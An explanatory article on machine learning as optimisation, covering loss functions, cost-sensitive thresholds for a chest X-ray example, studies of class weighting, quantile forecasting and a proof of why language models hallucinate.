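# AI as optimisation: how performance criteria shape what a system does and which objectives it pursues

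## What does it mean to treat AI as an optimisation problem?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems for tasks such as recognising images, translating text, forecasting demand or playing games. Programmers once wrote the rules of these systems by hand. Most AI systems now come from machine learning, in which developers choose a numerical measure of how well a system does its task and a computer searches a huge space of possible systems for one that scores well. Mathematicians call this kind of search an optimisation problem. Treating AI this way emphasises the choice of measure, because the search selects for whatever raises the score, and the resulting system has qualities that nobody measured only by accident.

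*Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) quotes the standard definition of machine learning, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave in 1997. A program learns from experience E if its performance at a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with E. In Mitchell's checkers example, repeated in LSU's *Machine Learning* course notes, the task is playing the game; P might be the share of games won, and E a long run of practice games. The definition does not require P to be a good measure of what anybody wants. Training for games won puts no pressure on the program to win quickly, and if the developers score captured pieces instead, they may end up with a program that captures greedily and loses.

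An optimisation problem has variables, which the solver may set; an objective function, which turns each setting of the variables into a single number to lower or raise; and usually constraints, which rule some settings out. In standard notation:

$$\min_{x}\; F(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \le 0,\;\; h_j(x) = 0$$

Here $x$ stands for the variables, $F$ for the objective function, and $g_i$ and $h_j$ for the constraints. Maximising $F$ is equivalent to minimising $-F$.

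Suppose a hospital has a program that scores every chest X-ray for pneumonia and flags those above some threshold, moving them to the front of the radiologist's queue. The variable is the threshold. The hospital might choose to maximise the share of pneumonia cases flagged, which is the objective, while flagging at most 10% of healthy patients, which is the constraint. Lowering the threshold flags more patients with pneumonia but also more healthy ones, so the best threshold is the lowest one that meets the constraint. At that threshold, the program flags the full 10% of healthy patients that the hospital allows.

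The best solution to an optimisation problem often lies at the very edge of a constraint. In linear problems with a finite optimum, at least one best solution always does, but in other problems the optimum can lie well inside the permitted region. LaCroix and Bengio apply this to companies, arguing that if repealing a law would raise the profit of a company that already maximises profit, the company was operating at the limit of that law.

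### Losses, rewards and the search

A loss function puts a number on a single answer: how bad it is to output $\hat{y}$ when the truth is $y$. The plainest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine-learning textbook, define the risk of a predictor $f$ as its expected loss over the whole population it might meet. No developer can compute the risk of an X-ray system, since it depends on patients who have not yet walked in. What the developer has is a file of $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and the average loss over that file is easy to work out:

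$$R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i),\, y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the function $f$ with the lowest $R_S$ from some family of functions. A classifier that gets 50 of 1,000 stored X-rays wrong has an empirical risk of 0.05 under the zero-one loss.

A low average on stored examples is only a means to an end. If $R(f)$ is the true risk, then

$$R(f) = R_S(f) + \big(R(f) - R_S(f)\big)$$

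A system's expected loss on new data, its true risk, equals its training loss plus the difference between the two. Hardt and Recht admit that this is a tautology, but the difference, called the generalisation gap, worries practitioners. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* gives a one-variable example in which the training loss is lowest near 1.0 and the true risk is lowest near 1.1, so minimising the training loss does not minimise the true risk. Developers therefore hold back some examples from training and test the finished system on them.

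An optimal predictor is not always a good one. Hardt and Recht illustrate this with abalone, a sea snail whose shell has rings. In their simplified data, the most accurate rule based only on the number of rings predicts "male" for up to eight rings and "female" for nine or more. This rule still errs often because the two sexes have similar ring counts.

Most current systems use some form of gradient descent as their search method. A neural network, the kind of function behind most of today's AI, contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The gradient is the list of slopes that shows how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The computer repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha \nabla L(w_t)$, where $w$ holds the parameters, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. With one parameter and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$,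 the slope is $w - 3$. If $w$ starts at 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$, successive steps move it to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, approaching 3. Stochastic gradient descent, the version in everyday use, estimates the slope from a single random example or a small batch instead of all the training data.

This method limits which losses developers can train on. The zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere because a tiny change to a parameter usually changes no answers, so there is no slope to follow. Developers instead train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, in the hope that lowering it will also lower the error count. Hardt and Recht say that theory sometimes justifies this hope, but that practitioners mostly rely on trial and error. The descent may also stop before it reaches the lowest possible loss, because a neural network's loss usually has many local minima, low points from which every small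 step leads upwards. Dive into Deep Learning treats such approximate solutions as good enough to be useful. An "optimised" AI system is therefore one that a search has improved, but seldom the best one possible.

Some tasks come without correct answers to copy. Nobody can label every position in checkers with the right move, but anyone can see who won. Reinforcement learning handles such cases. The system follows a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and collects rewards $r_t$, numbers that score how things go at each step $t$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total:

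$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} r_t\right]$$

Reinforcement learning is also optimisation, since a reward is a loss with its sign reversed, but the system's own actions determine what data it gets. It must try unfamiliar actions to learn what rewards they bring, which means passing up actions that already bring high rewards. Hardt and Recht trace the idea to the AI of the 1950s and to Samuel's checkers program of about 1959. They add that researchers realised only in the 1990s that these methods approximate dynamic programming, a technique for planning sequences of decisions that Richard Bellman had formulated in 1954.

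### Classification, prediction and prescription

The same method applies to three kinds of problem, which differ in what the system outputs. In the formulas below, $x$ is what the system observes, $Y$ is the unknown truth, $C$ is a cost, and "arg min" is the choice that minimises the expression after it.

| Kind of problem | Output | Formula | For one X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | a label $k$ | $\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_{k}\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(k, Y) \mid x]$ | "no pneumonia" |
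| Prediction | a number or a probability $f(x)$ | $f^{*} = \arg\min_{f}\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(f(X), Y)]$ | "10% chance of pneumonia" |
| Prescription | an action $a$ | $a^{*}(x) = \arg\min_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[C(a, Y) \mid x]$ | "call the patient back" |

The three entries in the last column can all be right for the same patient. Suppose the probability of pneumonia given the image is 0.10. A predictor should report 0.10. Under the zero-one loss, a classifier should choose the more probable label, "no pneumonia", which has probability 0.90. For the prescription, suppose the hospital assigns a loss of 1 to calling back a healthy patient, 20 to sending home a sick one, and 0 to the other two outcomes. Calling the patient back has an expected loss of 0.90 × 1 = 0.9, and sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2. The hospital should therefore call the patient back, even though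 the patient probably does not have pneumonia.

The formulas for classification and prescription are similar, and a developer can turn classification into prescription by writing the hospital's costs into the loss. People judge the outputs differently, however. They judge a label by whether it is correct, and the choice to call a patient back by whether it is sensible given the costs. Somebody at the hospital had to set those costs, by deciding that a missed pneumonia is twenty times as bad as a needless second visit. Powell's *What is AI?* makes a similar distinction between estimates and decisions. Estimates, which for Powell include both classification and prediction, are meant to come close to an unknown truth. Decisions set a quantity the decision-maker controls, and a cost function $C(S, x)$ scores them, where $S$ is all the information the decision needs and $x$ here is the decision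 itself. When decisions follow one another, as in reinforcement learning, the aim is to find a good policy, and Powell remarks that people rarely find an optimal one in practice.

Usage varies between authors. Hardt and Recht, for instance, apply "prediction" to any conjecture about something uncertain, labels included.

### Where language models fit

A large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, starts out as a predictor. Its developers take a vast collection of text and train a neural network to assign a probability to each possible next word, or strictly to each next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

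$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\theta}(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $w_i$ for the $i$-th token. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.05, it is about 3.0. Nobody has to label the data, because each token serves as the label for the text before it. Researchers call this way of getting labels from unlabelled data self-supervision. Hardt and Recht mention it as one way that learning without labels turns back into ordinary pattern recognition.

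Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem, writing a program or answering a user's question, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the code, another model, or a person who compares two answers. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The network is the same one as before, but its outputs now count as actions, and a sentence that would be a likely continuation of some web page may score poorly. At least two training criteria, applied one after the other, therefore shape a finished chatbot.

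### Four things that people call the objective

People arguing about what an AI system is "trying" to do often switch between four different things. The X-ray system shows how much these can differ.

People's wishes are the most loosely defined kind of objective. Patients with pneumonia want treatment before they get worse, healthy patients want to avoid needless scans and worry, and radiologists want a system that saves them time without making them careless. No number captures all of this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell criticises machines that pursue fixed objectives because such wishes are hard to write down completely.

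The operational criterion is the measure by which the hospital judges the system in use, such as the number of missed cases, the total cost under the weights of 20 and 1, or the hours of radiologists' time saved. The choice matters because, as Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, the same predictions can look excellent under one metric and inadequate under another. In medical diagnosis they often favour recall, the share of true cases that the system finds, because a missed case can do severe harm. But recall does not count false alarms, so a system that flagged every patient would have perfect recall.

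The training objective is the quantity that gradient descent lowers. For the X-ray system, this might be the average logarithmic loss over 100,000 archived images, with labels taken from old radiology reports. Language models are trained with the same kind of loss. The training objective differs from the operational criterion in form, because the search needs a smooth function. It also differs in content, because the labels record what a radiologist wrote, including the radiologist's mistakes. Unless the developers add weights, the loss also doesn't reflect the hospital's view that a missed case is twenty times as bad as a false alarm.

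The learned objective is the goal, if there is one, that best explains and predicts what the trained system does, including in situations unlike its training. Suppose the sickest patients in the archive were too weak to leave their beds, so staff X-rayed them with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of the image. A system that looks for cloudy patches in the lungs and one that looks partly for the mark could reach the same training loss, but they would behave very differently in a clinic that uses the portable machine for everybody. Because the two systems share a training objective, the hospital could not work out from the formula alone which one it had. An image classifier might simply have learned a rule, and the word "goal" fits better when a system plans and acts over many steps.

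The same ambiguity appears in policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, included objectives in the definition of an AI system in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The current wording, adopted on 8 November 2023, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", works out from its input what outputs to produce, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect physical or virtual environments. The earlier version referred to "human-defined" objectives, but a marked-up comparison from the OECD shows that the revision removed those words. The change leaves room for objectives that no person wrote down, including learned ones, though the definition doesn't specify which of the four the term covers.

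## How does the choice of loss shape what a classifier does?

The loss largely determines which kind of mistake a classifier makes more often. Suppose 3 of 1,000 chest X-rays show pneumonia, and a hospital assigns a loss of 99 to each missed case and 1 to each false alarm. A program that always answers "no" is 99.7% accurate, but it misses all three cases, for a total loss of 297. A second program catches all three but raises 100 false alarms, so it is only 90% accurate and its total loss is 100. If the hospital compared the programs by accuracy, it would choose the first, despite its higher loss.

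Liu and colleagues describe this as a common trap with rare conditions, because correct answers about the healthy majority dominate the score. Other metrics avoid the trap but have their own weaknesses. The second program's precision, the share of flagged patients who are really ill, is 3 out of 103, or about 3%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in a single number between 0 and 1, is about 0.06, which looks very poor even though this is the cheaper of the two programs. Its false positive rate looks much better, at 100 out of 997 healthy patients, or 10%. None of these metrics takes account of the hospital's ratio of 99 to 1.

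### The cost matrix and the threshold

A cost matrix states what each combination of answer and truth costs:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" | 0 | $C_{FP} = 1$ |
| Answer "no" | $C_{FN} = 99$ | 0 |

If a patient has pneumonia with probability $q$, answering "yes" costs $(1-q)\,C_{FP}$ on average and answering "no" costs $q\,C_{FN}$. "Yes" is therefore cheaper when

$$(1-q)\,C_{FP} < q\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

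Here the threshold is 1/100, or 0.01, so the hospital should answer "yes" even for a patient who is 98% likely to be healthy. The computer scientist Charles Elkan set out this rule in 2001. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two weights. With the earlier weights of 20 and 1, it would be 1/21, or about 0.048. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, a single threshold is not enough, and the classifier has to calculate the expected loss of each answer and choose the answer with the lowest.

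A ratio of 99 to 1 is high by the standards of practising doctors. Autor's lecture slides *Roy Models* (2026) summarise a study by the economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu of 4.7 million cases in the US veterans' health system. On average, the radiologists acted as if missing a pneumonia were 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of about 0.13. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer cases, so they must also have differed in how well they read the images.

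### From counting errors to log loss

To apply the threshold, the hospital needs a probability for each patient. Training a network directly on the hospital's costs will not produce one, because the total cost is as flat as the zero-one loss. Accuracy and F1 are flat in the same way.

The usual surrogate loss for classifiers is the log loss, or cross-entropy. When a classifier outputs a probability $p$ of pneumonia, the loss is $-\log p$ if the patient has the disease and $-\log(1-p)$ if not. For a sick patient, raising $p$ from 0.0080 to 0.0081 does not change the classifier's answer, but it lowers the loss from 4.83 to 4.82, so gradient descent has a slope to follow.

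The log loss also favours honest probabilities. If the true probability is $q$, the expected loss from reporting $p$, and its slope as $p$ changes, are

$$\bar{\ell}(p;q) = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\bar{\ell}}{dp} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the expected loss is lowest only at $p = q$. This makes the log loss strictly proper. For a patient whose true risk is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.199 for reporting 0.05, 0.240 for reporting 0.01, and 0.693 for reporting 0.5. The squared difference between $p$ and the outcome is also strictly proper, but the absolute difference is not. The expected absolute difference is $q(1-p)+(1-q)p$, which is lowest at $p = 0$ for any risk below one half. A system trained on it would do best by reporting zero for nearly every patient, which would make a threshold of 0.01 useless.

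A system that reached the lowest possible log loss would be calibrated, meaning that of the patients it gave a 5% chance of pneumonia, about 5 in 100 would have it. Real networks don't reach that point, and Liu and colleagues note that modern ones can be accurate but still far too confident. Calibration alone is also not enough. A system that gave all 1,000 patients a probability of 0.003 would be perfectly calibrated, but the hospital could not use it to identify who was ill. Its log loss would be worse than that of a calibrated system that could tell some of the patients apart, so log loss favours learning from the image as well as calibration.

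### When the loss and the metric part ways

A surrogate loss is consistent with a metric if reducing the loss to its lowest possible value also brings the metric to its best value. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) stress in *Beyond Surrogates* that this guarantee applies only at that lowest value, which real training seldom reaches. Before that point, two metrics with the same optimum can move in opposite directions. For example, a recommender system may improve the order of items far down its list, which raises the share of all pairs it ranks correctly, while worsening the few results at the top that people actually see.

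*Value-Monotonicity Matters* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) studied the problem in models that predict patients' survival. Researchers usually train these models on likelihood losses, which are related to the log loss, but judge them by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order of risk. Multiplying every patient's risk score by the same positive number changes the loss but not the order, so the C-index stays the same. Training can therefore lower the loss for a long time without improving the ranking.

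Chen and colleagues measured how closely the loss and the C-index moved together in the second half of training on 18 datasets, with 1 meaning perfect agreement in rank. Agreement ranged from slightly below 0 to about 0.53 for the standard losses, and from 0.96 to 0.99 for a loss they designed as a smoothed count of wrongly ordered pairs. Even so, the finished models ranked patients about equally well. The mismatch mattered when the loss was used to choose which version of a model to keep. Choosing by the loss instead of the C-index usually made little difference to the C-index, but on the worst dataset it lowered the C-index of one standard method by 0.11. With the new loss, the drop was never more than 0.011.

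Training produces a new version of the network after every epoch, a full pass through the training data. Developers often stop once some measure on held-out data has failed to improve for a set number of epochs, and the obvious measure to watch is the metric they care about. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, found that this can backfire. They trained small networks with log loss on 26 datasets of tabular data and judged them by macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes. Then they compared the version that each rule kept with the best version from the whole run:

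| Measure used to choose the version | Shortfall when training ran to the end | Shortfall when training stopped after 20 epochs without improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 17% | 43% |
| Log loss | 31% | 34% |

The figures are 95th percentiles, so one run in twenty did at least this badly. Macro-F1 was the better guide for choosing a version from a completed run but the worse one for deciding when to stop, probably because it changes only when a predicted class changes. It can therefore stay the same for 20 epochs while the probabilities are still improving. A few confident mistakes, however, can dominate the log loss. Giving the true class a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the total, about as much as thirteen answers that each give it a probability of 0.5. In the same study's image experiments, another loss often worked best, and no measure was best in every case.

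### Putting the costs into the training loss

The hospital can apply its 99-to-1 ratio at either of two points. It can train the network on plain log loss and apply the costs to the finished probabilities, or it can multiply the log loss on every pneumonia image by 99 during training. Many developers do the second, but the reasoning behind it failed in experiments by Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Misaligned by Design*, calls this reasoning the aligned learning premise, which here means that a network trained on the hospital's priorities should learn what matters most to the hospital.

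Autor and colleagues ran their main experiment on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or with "no finding". They trained a 121-layer network to classify them, and in each variant gave one disease 99 times the weight of any other class. They also trained the same network without class weights and adjusted its probabilities afterwards with a formula. In a second experiment, they did the same with a vision transformer, an image model built on the design behind today's language models. They trained it on CIFAR, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and gave the extra weight to the hardest category in each, cats and maple trees. They ran every variant five times. They also scaled the weights so that a network that predicted only from how common each class was would have the same loss with or without weighting, which kept the size of the training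 steps comparable.

The table gives the average weighted log loss on test images, where lower is better. The networks in the first column of figures were trained to reduce this same loss.

| Class with extra weight | Weights in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
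| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| All classes, the rarer the heavier | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Adjusting afterwards performed best in every row. In all but one row, its worst run of five beat the best of five with weighted training. The exception was infiltration, the most common of the four diseases, where the gain was smallest. For pneumonia, the adjusted network was ahead at every epoch of every run.

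The advantage shrank when Autor and colleagues scored the final answers instead of the probabilities, weighting each correct answer by its class. The pneumonia score rose from 0.292 to 0.309. The averages for cardiomegaly and infiltration stayed the same to three decimal places, and the average for cats rose from 0.988 to 0.989. A hospital that acts only on the labels might therefore notice little difference in many of these cases.

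### Learning and choosing

Autor and colleagues explain the result with an idea from economics. They treat the network as if it had separate incentives for two tasks: learning from the image how probable each disease is, and choosing what to report given that probability. They add that the network need not be divided this way internally.

Weighting handles the choosing correctly. With weights $w_1$ on pneumonia and $w_0$ on its absence, the report that minimises the expected weighted loss is

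$$p^{w}(q)=\frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q+w_0(1-q)}$$

At a weighting of 99 to 1, a true probability of 0.05 becomes 4.95/(4.95 + 0.95), or about 0.84. A true probability of 0.01 becomes 0.5, so 0.5 is the right threshold for the program to answer "yes". Autor and colleagues used the same formula to adjust the unweighted network. The formula can also be reversed to turn a reported 0.84 back into 0.05. If both networks had learned the same things from the images, the two methods would have led to the same decisions.

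On this account, the weighting makes it harder for the network to learn. Weighted reports bunch together near the top of the scale, where a risk of 0.20 becomes 0.96 and a risk of 0.35 becomes 0.98, so telling such patients apart does little to reduce the loss. Suppose the features learned so far identify a group of patients with a 20% risk, and another feature of the image would split the group into equal halves with risks of 5% and 35%. Learning that feature lowers the plain log loss by 0.077 per patient. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which keep the 99-to-1 ratio and the same total as two weights of 1, it lowers the loss by only 0.009. The slope that gradient descent follows towards the feature is therefore much gentler. Multiplying both weights by a large number would not help, since developers would have to shrink the training steps to match.

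At very low risks, separating cases more finely can lower the weighted loss more than the plain loss. Splitting a group with a 1% risk into halves at 0.2% and 1.8% lowers the weighted loss by 0.0041 and the plain loss by 0.0037. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and say it might be the better method where the early stages of learning are very easy.

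In the lecture slides, Autor links the result to the radiologists. A radiologist can change the threshold and still read the images as well as before, but weighted training appears to both change the threshold and worsen the reading.

The experiments support this explanation but don't rule out others. If training always found the lowest possible weighted loss on the training images, no other method could do better on those images by that measure. The weighted networks must therefore have fallen short either because training didn't find that minimum or because what they learned didn't carry over to new images. The second possibility suggests a simpler cause, which is that the network depends heavily on a small sample. Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training images, and a weight of 99 gives those images nearly a quarter of the total weight. Autor and colleagues consider a similar statistical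 explanation. They reject it mainly because it predicts that unweighted training should do better even without the adjustment, which isn't what happens. That argument is weaker than it looks, because unadjusted probabilities are on the wrong scale for the weighted measure and would score badly on it however much the network had learned.

### How far the result reaches

The finding favours unweighted training only if the costs are applied afterwards. A developer who trains without weights and then forgets to apply the costs will do worse, by the weighted measure, than one who trains with weights.

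It also rests on a narrow set of tests, almost all of which used a ratio of 99 to 1. Autor and colleagues picked the best epoch of each run by its score on the test images, which inflates the scores of both methods, although the pneumonia result does not depend on that choice. Three of the four researchers had earlier studied a simpler network that only detected whether an image showed pneumonia, and there the effect was statistically significant but small. They take this as a sign that the harm grows with the complexity of the task, but two kinds of image problem are hardly enough to establish that.

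In the most direct reply, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, another economist, Gans (2026), largely agrees and tries to establish when the result should hold in general. Developers rarely minimise a loss alone. They usually add a penalty on large parameters or stop training early, and both pull the reported probabilities towards the middle. In the extreme case, a group of patients below the threshold and a group above it get the same score, and no later adjustment can separate them. Gans proves that unweighted training is at least as good as weighted training, however much each kind of error matters, provided that weighting reduces the value of extra information in training. For the log loss with two classes, this condition is guaranteed only if neither weight exceeds 1. If a weight is above 1, the condition may fail, and weighting could then make a network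 learn more. The weights in the CIFAR-10 experiment averaged 1, which puts the weight on cats at about 9, so this simple version of the guarantee would not cover one of the clearest results it is meant to explain.

Work on rare classes, where developers use the same weights to make up for a shortage of examples, mostly supports the same conclusion. In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, moving the threshold gave the best classification and left calibration unchanged, while the other remedies harmed it. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), on clinical risk models, notes that moving the threshold of a well-calibrated model can often catch as many extra cases as retraining on rebalanced data. However, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that class weights barely affected the calibration of tree ensembles, which combine many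 decision trees. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies rose from 0.052 to 0.058. Discarding examples of the common class harmed calibration far more.

Weighting sometimes helps. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026) describes systems that look for faults in computer logs and were almost certain of their wrong answers. Class weights cut their confidence in those answers from 0.996 to 0.718 and improved calibration. *AlignedHPO* (2026) includes a toy problem in which training with the same weights as the final measure gave a weighted loss of 0.20, against 0.26 for plain log loss. But the plain version apparently wasn't adjusted after training, and Autor and colleagues also found that weighted training did better than unadjusted plain training. Where the two classes overlap in the toy problem, the true probability is 2/3. The formula above would convert this to 0.89, the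 value the weighted loss favours, so an adjustment should close most of the gap.

Developers who put weights into training may not be able to get the right ones from the cost ratio. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studied retraining only the last layer of a network. It found that the best weights differed from the textbook values, and that in models with enough parameters relative to the data, no finite weight evened out the error rates of the two classes. Setting a threshold is simpler, but developers cannot tell from a calibration check whether they need to move it. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) compared 540 pairs of runs over 45 tasks and found practically no correlation between a model's calibration error and the gain in F1 from tuning its threshold. This is less surprising given the cost rule, because even perfectly calibrated probabilities need a threshold of 0.01 when a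 miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm.

This assumes that somebody applies the threshold. Gans argues that weighted training can be better when users find that too hard, because it does the calculation for them. A busy doctor may ignore a reported risk of 5% but act on a report of 84%, even though 5% is the true risk and 84% also reflects the hospital's costs. In *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, Bryan and Gans (2026) extend the argument to people who combine a prediction with their own checks, and conclude that the most accurate model overall is generally not the most useful one for them.

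## What does a system trained to predict aim at?

A forecast reduces many possible outcomes to one number, and the loss determines which number scores best. Suppose a shop sells 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 umbrellas on five days. Its forecasting program has no weather data and cannot tell the days apart, so it has to give the same forecast $m$ for each day.

Under squared loss, the average loss and its slope are

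$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(y_i-m)^2, \qquad 2\,(m-\bar{y})$$

where $y_i$ is the demand on day $i$ and $\bar{y}$ is the mean demand. The slope is zero only at the mean, so the best forecast is 20/5 = 4.

Absolute loss measures each error by its size, without squaring it. Raising $m$ slightly increases the error on every day at or below $m$ and reduces it by the same amount on every day above. When $m$ is just under 2, one day lies below it and four lie above, so raising it reduces the loss. When $m$ is just over 2, three days lie below it and two lie above, so lowering it reduces the loss. The best forecast is therefore 2, the median.

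Now suppose the loss charges 9 for each umbrella by which the forecast falls short and 1 for each umbrella by which it is too high. Let $F(m)$ be the share of days with demand of $m$ or less. Raising the forecast slightly adds to the loss at a rate of $F(m)$ and saves at a rate of $9\,(1-F(m))$, so it pays to keep going while

$$9\,(1-F(m)) > F(m) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad F(m) < 0.9$$

$F(m)$ is 0.8 for any forecast from 3 up to just under 12, so the best forecast is 12, the 90th percentile. This is the lowest value that covers at least 90% of the days. In general, with penalties of $c_u$ for underestimates and $c_o$ for overestimates, the best forecast is the quantile at level $c_u/(c_u+c_o)$. Equal penalties give a level of 0.5, which is the median again.

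| Forecast | Average squared loss | Average absolute loss | Average loss with 9-to-1 charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (median) | 20.4 | 2.4 | 20.0 |
| 4 (mean) | 16.4 | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| 12 (90th percentile) | 80.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Each of the three forecasts is the right answer to a different question. The shop never sold exactly 4 umbrellas, and it sold more than 4 on only one day in five, so 4 is a poor description of a typical day. But it is the right number for working out total sales, since five days at 4 make 20. The mean is sensitive to extreme days. If the shop had sold 112 umbrellas on its busiest day instead of 12, the mean would be 24 and the median would still be 2. A developer who picks squared loss for convenience has therefore chosen to predict the mean, even if nobody wanted that forecast.

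With weather data, the program could give a separate forecast for rainy days, but the loss would still determine whether it gave the mean, the median or some other quantile of demand on those days. The program could also avoid the choice by reporting a probability for every possible level of demand: 0.2 for 1, 0.4 for 2, 0.2 for 3 and 0.2 for 12. The shop could then calculate whichever summary it needed. The log loss, which developers use for language models, rewards this kind of report.

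### What next-word training rewards

Because the log loss is strictly proper, a language model's expected loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text. The model therefore forecasts text, and its predictions come closer to the truth only to the extent that true statements are common in its training data or that learning a truth helps it predict other text.

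Suppose 70% of the passages answering some question repeat a popular myth, and the other 30% give the right answer. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.7 and the truth 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.61 on that answer. A model that gives the myth 0.01 and the truth 0.99 has an expected loss of 3.23. Training would strongly favour the first model, although most users would want the second.

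In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that cleaner data would not solve the problem. They prove that a model can be expected to produce some hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods, even if every sentence in its training data is true. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with 600 billion parameters, for lead researcher Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

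### From writing to checking

In their proof, Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with recognising them. They divide all plausible strings of text into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The training text follows a probability distribution $p$ that gives errors zero probability, and the trained model has its own distribution $\hat{p}$. The model's error rate, $\text{err} = \hat{p}(E)$, is the probability that it produces an error.

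For the second task, build a test in which half the strings come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A classifier has to decide whether each string is valid. Any language model can serve as this classifier if a string counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of the test that this "is it valid?" classifier gets wrong. Then

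$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The factor of 2 appears because errors make up only half the test. The term $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid strings. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. The strings that the model rates above the threshold have one total probability under the model and another under the training distribution, and $\delta$ is the difference between the two.

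The bound takes only a few lines to prove. Let $A$ be the set of strings rated above the threshold. The classifier makes mistakes on valid strings outside $A$ and on errors inside $A$, so

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = p(V \setminus A) + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}$$

Each error inside $A$ has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so the second term is at most $\hat{p}(E \cap A)$. The first term is the training distribution's probability outside $A$, which is at most $\delta$ more than the model's probability outside $A$. The model's probability outside $A$ is split between valid strings and errors. The valid strings contribute at most $|V|/|E|$, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The errors contribute $\hat{p}(E \setminus A)$. The errors inside and outside $A$ together make up the model's error rate, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \le \text{err}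 + |V|/|E| + \delta$, which rearranges to the bound.

Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. For 1,000 people and a 365-day year, there are 1,000 true statements of the form "X was born on this date" and 364,000 false ones. If none of the birthdays appear in the training data, a model with no other information about them gives each statement a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000. The classifier therefore rejects every statement, including the true ones, which make up half the test. With $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

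### Facts that appear once

A model can't be expected to state a birthday it has never come across. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such gaps a large body of text leaves by counting the facts that appear in it exactly once. The statistical idea dates from 1953. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird will be of a new species is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A large number of single sightings therefore suggests that many species remain unseen.

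Birthdays work the same way, since no pattern links a person's name to a date. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts. The model may well have memorised some of the dates that appear once, but the 20% is an estimate of the share of birthday facts missing from the data altogether. A model that matches the overall distribution of text will also write about the people whose birthdays are missing, and it will invent dates for them.

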